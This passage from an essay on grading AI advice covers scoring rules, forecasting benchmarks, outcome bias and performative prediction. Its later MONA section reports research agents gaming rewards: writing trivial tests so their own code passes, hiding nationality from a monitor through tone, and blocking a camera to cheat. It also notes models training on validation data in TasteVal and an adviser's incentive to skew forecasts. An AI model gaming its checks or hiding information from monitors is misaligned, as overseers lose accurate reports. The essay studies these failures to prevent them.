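| 90% | +0.48 | −1.16 | +0.07 |

If the client wins her appeal, training favours the 90% forecast most, although it was too high. Over many similar clients, the 90% forecast is penalised so heavily for the losses that the 70% forecast, the closest of the four to the true chance of winning, scores best on average. Subtracting the group's average score also removes some of the effect of luck. When an appeal that looked hopeless succeeds, all four forecasts score badly, but the model learns only from the differences between their scores.

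The researchers trained the model on 5,120 questions and tested it on later ones. On 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and its expected calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10. It also beat Qwen3-235B, which is seven times its size but did not have this training and scored 0.211. The original model was weak, barely better than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25. But taking the median of seven of its forecasts only lowered the score to 0.239, so most of the gain must have come from the training.

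*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a way to train agents on forecasts of events that are still pending. The system stores each forecast with its reasoning, adds the reward when the event resolves, and then trains on the completed record. Three open-source agents became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. An AI insurance adviser could learn from its current clients this way, but the developer would have to correct for the delay in outcomes, because the first to arrive might be mostly favorable.

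### Five scoring rules, one model

In theory, all proper scoring rules reward the same forecast. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule matters in practice. They trained versions of GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions about news events, changing only the reward, and tested each version on another 965 questions. Most of the researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software built the questions.

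Two of the five rewards were the logarithmic and Brier scores. A third, the spherical score, is q / √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the probability given to what happened. The other two were beta scores, which give errors more weight in some parts of the probability scale than in others. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%.

| Reward in training | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Correct ordering |
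|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 72.5% |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 74.1% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 75.1% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 73.5% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 73.7% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 73.7% |

The last column measures discrimination, which is how often the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Random guessing would score 50%.

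About 28.5% of the test events happened, so always forecasting 28.5% would have given a Brier score of 0.204. Training with the Brier reward raised the model's skill score relative to that baseline from 0.09 to 0.19, though most of the error remained.

All five rules give the best expected score to the true probability, but they penalise near misses differently. Suppose an adviser says 10% when the true chance is 5%, or 55% when it is 50%. The expected Brier score worsens by 0.0025 in both cases. The expected logarithmic score worsens by 0.017 in the first case and 0.005 in the second, so it penalises the same five-point error more than three times as heavily when the event is rare. Beta(8,8) hardly penalises the first error at all. With unlimited training, a model would eventually correct every error under any of these rules. Real training stops much earlier, after the model has corrected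 mainly the errors that its reward penalised heavily. Most of the events in this experiment didn't happen, so many good forecasts were low, and Beta(8,8) gave the model little incentive to get those right. This probably helps explain the model's poor calibration.

The standard version of this method divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can also undermine the incentives of a proper scoring rule. With the four forecasts for the insurance client, the division would shrink the heavy penalty for a confident mistake. If 75% of such clients win, the 90% forecast would have the highest average advantage, 0.49, compared with 0.40 for the more accurate 70% forecast. Turtel and colleagues left out the division to preserve the scoring rule's incentives.

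The order in the table is uncertain because each row comes from a single training run. When the team trained three models with each reward, the logarithmic reward gave a slightly better average Brier score than the Brier reward, 0.1651 compared with 0.1662. The three models trained with the Brier reward ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so random variation between training runs affected the score more than the choice of reward did. The logarithmic reward kept its advantage in calibration, with an average error of 0.043 compared with 0.066.

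The team also used a statistical model to divide the improvement into three sources: less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), more information about which events will happen, and less noise (random scatter in the forecasts). As a percentage of the original model's error, the estimates were:

| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
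| Brier | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

In the repeated runs, the Brier reward again produced more informative but noisier forecasts than the logarithmic reward. The noise hurts a client who asks once and acts on the answer, but a developer can remove much of it by averaging several forecasts.

Reduced bias was the largest source of improvement under both rewards. It is also the easiest improvement to achieve without training, by using a reliability diagram to correct the model's percentages. The researchers compared their models with the original, not with a corrected copy, so a simple correction might have achieved a good part of the gain.

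### AI forecasters and the best human ones

In July 2026, several AI systems on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters' median forecast were equally accurate, a gap at least as large in the same direction would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems are as good as superforecasters, but they came sooner than expected. Kučinskas and colleagues had extended the trend in scores and estimated that parity would arrive in May 2027, with an interval from April 2026 to May 2028.

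The comparison rests on fewer outcomes than the benchmark's size suggests. Only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved, and the rest were still open two years after the forecasts. Dominus could reproduce the superforecasters' published score on market questions from those 57 alone, so ForecastBench no longer seems to use the crowd's forecast as a provisional answer for open questions. The overall score gives equal weight to market questions and to questions about data series such as share prices, so the 57 outcomes count as much as the superforecasters' 521 results on data series.

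Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, though they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI bots compete with professional forecasters recruited for the series. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

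Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so only the best bots come close to matching them.

These rankings don't show how much outcome-based training contributed, because Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good set-up of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

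### How many outcomes a ranking needs

When two forecasters answer the same questions, an evaluator can subtract one's squared error from the other's on each question. This cancels out much of the luck, because both forecasters face the same outcomes. If the differences have standard deviation s over n independent questions, the standard error of their average is s/√n.

On the 200 appeals, the adviser's Brier score was 0.049 better than the score of the rival who told everyone 34%. The per-appeal differences in score have a standard deviation of 0.25, so the standard error is 0.25/√200 = 0.018. A 95% interval for the adviser's lead runs from about 0.014 to 0.085. The adviser very probably beats the base rate, but its true lead could be small.

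Two good forecasters are harder to separate. Suppose their Brier scores really differ by 0.01 and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 / 0.01)² = 1,764

or about 1,800 questions. With 900, the test would miss the gap about half the time. If the forecasters answered different questions and each one's squared errors had a standard deviation of 0.25, the evaluator would need about 9,800 questions for each of them.

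The figure of 0.15 is realistic. In the five-rule experiment, the model trained on the Brier reward beat the original model by 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.031. With 965 questions, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.155. The test was large enough to show that training helped, but far too small to tell which of the two best rewards was better, because their scores differed by only 0.0005.

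FutureEval's seasons are small for the same reason. Metaculus's 95% interval for the bots' spring score against the professionals ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so Metaculus would have needed more than eight times as many questions for the interval around a gap of 1.25 points to exclude zero. For the summer's gap of 0.26 points, it would have needed nearly 600 times as many.

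All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the adviser forecasts every Monday whether an insurer will pay at least 50 claims in the next three weeks. Consecutive forecasts overlap by two weeks, so one bad month at the insurer spoils several of them. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test for such cases in 1995:

DM = average difference / √(V/n)

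V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γ₁ is the covariance between differences one week apart, γ₂ is the covariance between those two weeks apart, and so on. With many forecasts, a DM value beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level. If the correlation is 0.6 at one week and 0.3 at two, V is 1 + 2 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 2.8 times the ordinary variance, so the evaluator needs about 4,900 forecasts instead of 1,800.

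The same problem arises without a weekly schedule. ForecastBench asks for up to eight forecasts of a single data series on different dates, and a forecaster who misjudges the trend may get them all wrong. An evaluator can group all the forecasts about one series, or all the appeals to one insurer, when calculating the standard error.

### When only first place pays

Contests can reward bad forecasts even when they use a proper score. Suppose ten forecasters all correctly believe that each of ten unrelated appeals has a 70% chance of succeeding. If they all say 70%, they tie and split the prize, so each gets a tenth of it. If one of them instead says 85% every time, knowing that this is too high, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.2325. But she now beats everybody whenever eight or more appeals succeed, which happens 38% of the time, so her expected winnings nearly quadruple.

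The effect is this large because her rivals all agree, but the same incentive exists whenever only first place is rewarded. Coming last is then no worse than coming second, so a forecaster should prefer a gamble that could produce a very good or very bad score to a reliably decent one. A company with several entries can take a different gamble with each.

An organiser can avoid this by paying in proportion to the score. If there has to be a single prize for two contestants, a lottery works:

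chance of winning = 1/2 + (rival's Brier score − own Brier score) / 2

Against an honest rival, saying 85% now lowers her chance of winning the prize from 50% to 48.9%. The drawback is that skill barely affects who wins, since a Brier score that is better by 0.01 raises a forecaster's chance by only half a percentage point.

A high place in a contest is therefore weak evidence on its own. In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes one such agent, takes this as a sign that AI is close to the best humans. But he compares the results to exhibition matches and warns against concluding that AI and the best humans are equal.

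### From forecasts to recommendations

Outcome-based training works for forecasts because one outcome can score every forecast of the same event. Alternative recommendations are harder to score because the client can follow only one of them. A developer can train a recommender this way only when it is possible to try every option or simulate the untried ones.

Machine-learning experiments are such a case, because a computer can run any of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose them. The model acts as a researcher with a goal, such as training a better language model from given data. It describes an experiment, a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, and the model reads the results and chooses the next experiment. Every participant uses the same coding agent, so the scores depend on the choice of experiments, not on programming skill. Each attempt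 can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The final grade comes from test data that the researcher never sees.

The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each of the eight tasks as the standard. They then compared how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can be many times higher on one task than another. Each attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

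The apparent rate of progress depends heavily on which outcome is measured. The best models' results have doubled every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing time, but about every 15 months when measured by the quality of the final result, regardless of the time taken.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is similar to TasteVal, but it grades models on whether they agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. On 92 pairs, estimated human agreement was 77%, while Claude Fable 5 reached 60%. In TasteVal, which grades against what happened, a different model beat the experts. The two tests also covered different kinds of research, so these results don't directly contradict each other. Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so we can't tell whether the model was wrong when it disagreed with the researchers.

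Grading on results doesn't prevent cheating. The most common violation in TasteVal submissions was training on the data meant for checking progress. The researchers used another AI model to flag possible violations, then confirmed them by hand. They found none in the final submissions of four of the strongest models.

TasteVal is also an unusually easy setting for advice, because the researcher gets a clear score within minutes of each experiment and can change course many times. In a harder version of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. The multiplier of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Most people who ask for advice are in a situation closer to the harder version. The insurance client has one appeal, and nobody can give her an exact score that combines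 the money, the paperwork and the worry.

Models in TasteVal also tended to accept small improvements too readily. The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored gains smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. An adviser with the same habit might change its recommendation after three appeals that succeeded by luck.

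Finance also offers clear scores, but they arrive more slowly. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times backtested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards, and the system did about as well as the market. The Fed makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers few outcomes. An investor also can't profit from a forecast that only matches the market, because the price already reflects it.

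For business advice, the Kenyan trial by Otis and colleagues remains a closer parallel to TasteVal because it scored an AI adviser by revenue and profit. But its results also depended on which suggestions the owners followed, whereas TasteVal gives every recommendation to the same coding agent. To tell whether the advice itself caused a poor result, a developer would need to record what each owner did with it.

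## When is immediate human judgement the better grader?

A lawyer who handles insurance claims can read the adviser's reply in a few minutes and notice an invented policy clause or a missed deadline. She doesn't have to wait for the insurer's decision, and the result of the appeal can't sway her.

### Good advice that ends badly

Suppose one adviser's recommendations turn out well 70% of the time and another's 50%, and each advises ten clients. The better adviser will have more successes 76% of the time, the two will tie 12% of the time, and the worse adviser will have more successes the other 12%. So about one time in four, comparing their outcomes won't identify the better adviser.

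People also find it hard to disregard luck once they know how things turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the students read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, even though the physician had the same information and took the same risk in both versions. The researchers called this outcome bias.

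Outcomes also affected ratings when the decision maker clearly knew no more than the people judging him. In another experiment, a man chose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he turned it down. Participants rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

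Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a larger gap than in the original. This is the only replication listed in FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes shouldn't count, while most people in the replication thought they should, so the larger gap may partly reflect a different idea of what makes a decision good. But the 44 people in the replication who rejected the use of outcomes still gave higher ratings after a success, 1.71 compared with 0.96.

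This is a good reason not to show outcomes to people who are grading an adviser's reasoning. It is a weaker objection to scoring rules, because a formula applies the same penalty to every failed 70% forecast and involves no judgement about carelessness. Luck also averages out over many cases. If the two advisers had 50 clients each, the worse one would tie or win only about 2% of the time. Baron and Hershey accept outcomes as evidence when the decision maker may have known things that the judge doesn't, and when similar decisions recur, so that results can improve the probabilities used next time. Both conditions usually apply to an AI adviser, because its developer can't fully inspect what the advice was based on, and the adviser may handle the same kind of claim thousands of times.

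When decisions are rare or slow to resolve, graders can also assess how the system makes them. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, discusses AI systems that decide which insurance claims need a specialist's review. A claim that looks routine may deteriorate for reasons nobody could have foreseen, and a mishandled one may settle without trouble. Helzner therefore suggests also checking whether the system combines probabilities and stakes according to a stated standard, such as expected utility.

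An evaluator could test the appeals adviser this way in an afternoon by varying the cost of an appeal and its chance of success, then checking that the recommendation changes where it should. But the adviser could pass this test and still do harm, because its recommendation to file an $800 appeal follows correctly from the inflated 90% forecast. The test checks only whether the recommendation follows from the forecast, so the evaluator would still need outcomes to check the forecast itself.

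### Judging only the disasters

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public, and in 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to illustrate the habit of examining forecasts only after a disaster, under which forecasters do best by always predicting one.

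A simulation compared two forecasters on 10,000 observations whose average was zero. One forecaster used all the information available. The other, an "extremist", had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all the information | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always says zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

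The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best in the extreme cases. A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, since the extremist also scored best on the highest 5% of cases under the CRPS and the logarithmic score.

A developer could easily make this mistake with complaints. Suppose only clients who lost their appeals complain, and the developer scores the adviser on those 132 cases. The adviser's Brier score would be 0.158, while a pessimist who tells every client they have a 10% chance of winning would score 0.01 and appear far better. Over all 200 appeals, the pessimist scores 0.282, which is much worse than the adviser's 0.175 and worse than always predicting the base rate. Training on complaints would teach the adviser to discourage everyone, including people with excellent claims.

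The mistake is common in ordinary business. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, prompting people to ask immediately whether anyone predicted the demand. In hindsight, even a calibrated forecast for such days seems too low.

Grading every reply on the day it is written has the advantage that the grader can't select cases by their outcomes. An outcome-based evaluation can get the same protection by scoring every case. If a developer wants to look at only part of the record, Lerch and his co-authors recommend choosing cases by the forecast, as a reliability diagram does. It would be fair to examine all the clients who heard 90%, for example, but not all those who lost. Some proper scores give extra weight to extreme values and still rank the extremist last, but in the simulations they were generally no better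 than ordinary scores at telling two forecasters apart.

Intelligence agencies have faced this problem for decades. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe how critics blame analysts for false alarms and missed warnings, even when nobody could have predicted the event. They propose replacing the blame that follows a single failure with more systematic scoring against outcomes, done openly and in a way that politicians on both sides will trust.

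### Faults that no outcome will reveal

Immediate human judgement is the better grader when advice is faulty regardless of its outcome. Suppose an AI adviser doesn't tell a client about an insurer's settlement offer because it expects an appeal to pay more. If she appeals and wins, outcome scoring credits the adviser, even though it denied her the choice between settling and appealing. A reply that humiliates someone for missing a deadline is also wrong whether or not she gets her money. A developer could ask clients later whether they felt respected and informed, but that would be another rating, and a client who never learned about the offer can't object that it was left out.

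Other harms are too serious to wait for. Suppose one reply in 10,000 tells a sick client to stop taking an expensive medicine until the insurer has decided. A developer who relied on outcomes would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of encountering one such reply, and by then clients would have received three on average. A nurse could reject the reply on first reading. In the Kenyan clinics, physicians found some unsafe alerts by reading them, whereas the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

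For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no outcomes to learn from at all, and judgement is the only grader available.

However, experts can misjudge harm. Regulators had good medical reasons to approve the heart drug that trials later linked to more cardiac deaths. A reviewer who says that advice is safe is also making a forecast. A sensible process lets her block advice that looks dangerous, then follows up on the advice she lets through.

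### When the forecast changes the event

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to an explicit statement in 1956. Advice is meant to affect what people do, so the assumption often fails.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts also change traffic, because drivers avoid roads that are forecast to be busy.

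Suppose clients work harder on their appeals when they hear a higher forecast, so every ten points the adviser adds to the forecast raises the real chance of winning by 2.5 points. For one client, a forecast of 70% makes the real chance exactly 70%, and for another with a weaker claim, a forecast of 30% makes it exactly 30%.

| Honest forecast | Expected Brier score | Best-scoring forecast | Real chance after hearing it | Expected Brier score |
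|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.210 | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 20% | 27.5% | 0.205 |

In both cases the adviser gets a better score for a less accurate forecast. Its forecast pushes the event towards certainty, which shrinks p(1 − p), the part of the expected Brier score that an ordinary forecaster can't change. It therefore exaggerates to the first client and discourages the second, whose chance falls because of what she was told. Training can find such gains even when they are as small as they are here.

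*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecast as honest if it matches the forecaster's beliefs after the forecast has been announced. It proves that every strictly proper score sometimes rewards a forecast other than the honest one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. For the Brier score, the error in a case like the one above equals the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%, which is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points.

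A second difficulty arises when more than one forecast would come true if published. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers react to the forecast in such a way that the real probability of a run matches it if the AI says 10%, 60% or 90%. All three forecasts are honest, but their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the 10% and 90% forecasts tie for best, even though a run is unlikely under one and probable under the other.

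Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a score can be designed to bring the error as close to zero as we like, provided we know a limit on the forecast's influence. But such a score rewards accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper score can give this guarantee.

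Changing the training works better than changing the score. A developer can collect the outcomes that followed the last version's forecasts, fit a new version to them, release it and repeat. Each new version is fitted to outcomes it didn't affect, so it gains nothing by influencing events. If the adviser starts by telling the first client 50%, her real chance is 65%. The next version says 65%, the real chance becomes 68.75%, and the forecasts soon settle at 70%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such retraining converges when the loss function is well behaved and the model's influence isn't too strong, though it can fail to settle otherwise. Turtel and colleagues removed the incentive more simply by training on events that were over before the model made its forecast, so the forecast couldn't affect them.

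Other proposals keep the scoring but limit what the forecaster can gain. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and constructs scores that deter manipulation. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests that the system report a set of answers, so that it can't choose whichever self-fulfilling answer it prefers. A set of answers might suit a bank regulator, but a client deciding whether to appeal would probably find it hard to use.

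Some experimental evidence suggests that people adjust their choices towards an AI's predictions. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants one box containing $1 and a second containing either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only the second, which held the $3 only if an AI had predicted that they would leave the first. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid a dollar more. 41% left the sure dollar, compared with 26% when they believed that a random wheel had determined what was in the second box.

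In a later experiment with 201 people and five rounds, the "AI" made the same prediction every time. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their choices. Much of this may be ordinary learning, since the gain came from the group in which the second box was always empty and participants could see that leaving the dollar earned them nothing. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would still have concluded that the predictor was improving.

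### Approving each step in advance

An AI agent that takes many steps has more ways to influence its own grade. If the appeals adviser earns a reward for every recorded win and also writes the records, it could learn to steer difficult clients away or to record partial payments as wins. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes the incentive for such plans even when nobody notices them. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two kinds of training differ in what counts towards a step:

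ordinary training: reward now + rewards from all later steps

MONA: reward now + an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be

When an overseer grades each action immediately, they consider its likely consequences, but what happens later doesn't affect the reward. An agent trained this way has no incentive to use step one to set up a trick at step five, unless the overseer can see why step one is a good idea.

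The researchers tested MONA on three tasks designed to give the agent a chance to game its reward. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning points for passing its own tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on proper tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

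In the second task, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided each case from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to pass the information to itself through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model didn't, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

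The third task was a small grid game in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in a second box for extra points. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the team's released data that the agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of runs, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task properly in 99.9%.

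Those results used a perfect overseer, whose approval was calculated from the correct solution. When Heath replaced it with a model that had to learn what to approve, the best version still never cheated but did the task properly in only 11.9% of runs. Heath used far less training than the original team, which probably explains much of the drop. An agent that gets little done is also unlikely to cheat, so the lack of cheating is weaker evidence that the method prevents it.

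Even with a good overseer, an agent trained with MONA can't learn a plan whose merits the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo that at first baffled experts. MONA would probably never have learned it. The team intended the method for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, when developers could usually detect and correct cheating.

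MONA offers little protection when advice is given in a single reply. Farquhar's team says it can't prevent sycophancy, since one flattering answer needs no plan. The overseer grades each step by predicting its results, so the agent still gains by making a step look more promising than it is. Liang and colleagues designed hindsight training for that problem. Farquhar's team discusses this method and argues that showing raters the results, even simulated ones, brings back the incentive for longer schemes. They recommend that developers of very capable systems improve the raters in other ways.

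One of their experiments supports this. They approved each loan summary according to the decision that a frozen copy of the model then made from it, and the model in training soon learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality. The evidence comes from one artificial task, but the same could happen with any adviser that works over many steps and can influence its results. An adviser that answers one question and never learns who asked it has much less opportunity to do this, so hindsight training is the more useful of the two methods for that kind of adviser.

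### Answering for the method or the result

Employers have long faced a similar choice when evaluating employees. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) describes accountability in terms of who must answer to whom, for what, and with what consequences. People can be held accountable for how they reached a judgement (process accountability) or for whether it was right (outcome accountability).

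In laboratory tasks, people held accountable for their process tend to follow a rule even where it doesn't fit, while people held accountable for their results tend to abandon a rule that works. Earlier psychological research mostly favoured process accountability, because the pressure to be right seemed to make people's judgement worse.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested this over a much longer period. In a ten-month forecasting tournament on world politics, they randomly assigned more than a thousand people to be held accountable for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. The accuracy group did better than the process group. The group accountable for both came in between, and the gap between it and the accuracy group was small enough to be due to chance.

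A forecasting tournament is close to ideal for outcome accountability. It has plenty of questions, they resolve within months, and a bad forecast hurts nobody. Over ten months, forecasters also have time to learn from their mistakes, which they wouldn't have in a short laboratory session. People who rate AI advice rarely get that chance, because they seldom find out what happened to the person who asked.

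### Scoring the people who rate the advice

A developer can combine the two kinds of grading by using human judgement to screen replies and later outcomes to score predictions. For example, a claims lawyer reads the adviser's reply before the client does, and blocks it if it is dangerous or dishonest, or if it leaves out an important option. If she lets it through, she writes down her own estimate of the client's chances. When the insurer decides, the developer scores both her estimate and the adviser's against the decision.

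Suppose two lawyers read the replies to the 40 clients who were told "90%". One agrees with the figure, and the other puts every client's chance at 65%. Until the outcomes arrive, both might seem equally expert. Since 28 of the 40 won, the first lawyer's Brier score is 0.25 and the second's is 0.2125. The developer now has a reason to give the second lawyer's opinion more weight on similar claims, and the first lawyer can see from her reliability diagram that she is too easily persuaded.

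Two precautions follow from the earlier evidence. Lawyers who grade the reasoning shouldn't know how the case ended, or outcome bias will affect their grades. The developer could also check whether a lawyer blocks too much by sending out a random sample of the harmless borderline replies, but never the dangerous ones.

The outcome used to score raters also has to be reasonably common. The physicians in the Kenyan trial read the notes from 2,000 visits, and at the trial's overall failure rate only about 42 of those patients would have had a treatment failure. That is about seven for each of the six physicians, far too few to distinguish a good rater from a lucky one. A clinic would do better to score its raters on a more common outcome, such as whether a laboratory test confirmed the diagnosis.

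If the developer also uses the lawyers' judgements to train the adviser, it can reward each reply based on what a lawyer expects, and use the results of older cases to decide how much that lawyer's opinion counts. This keeps most of MONA's protection, because no reply is rewarded for its own outcome. Farquhar and colleagues would let a prediction market or a whole research team supply the approval, but they warn that traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict a high score and never mention the trick.

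If the developer scores a lawyer only on calibration, she has the same incentive. She may be right that a letter exaggerating the client's illness has a 90% chance of success. The developer therefore has to ask her separately whether the letter is acceptable, and let her reject it even if it would work.
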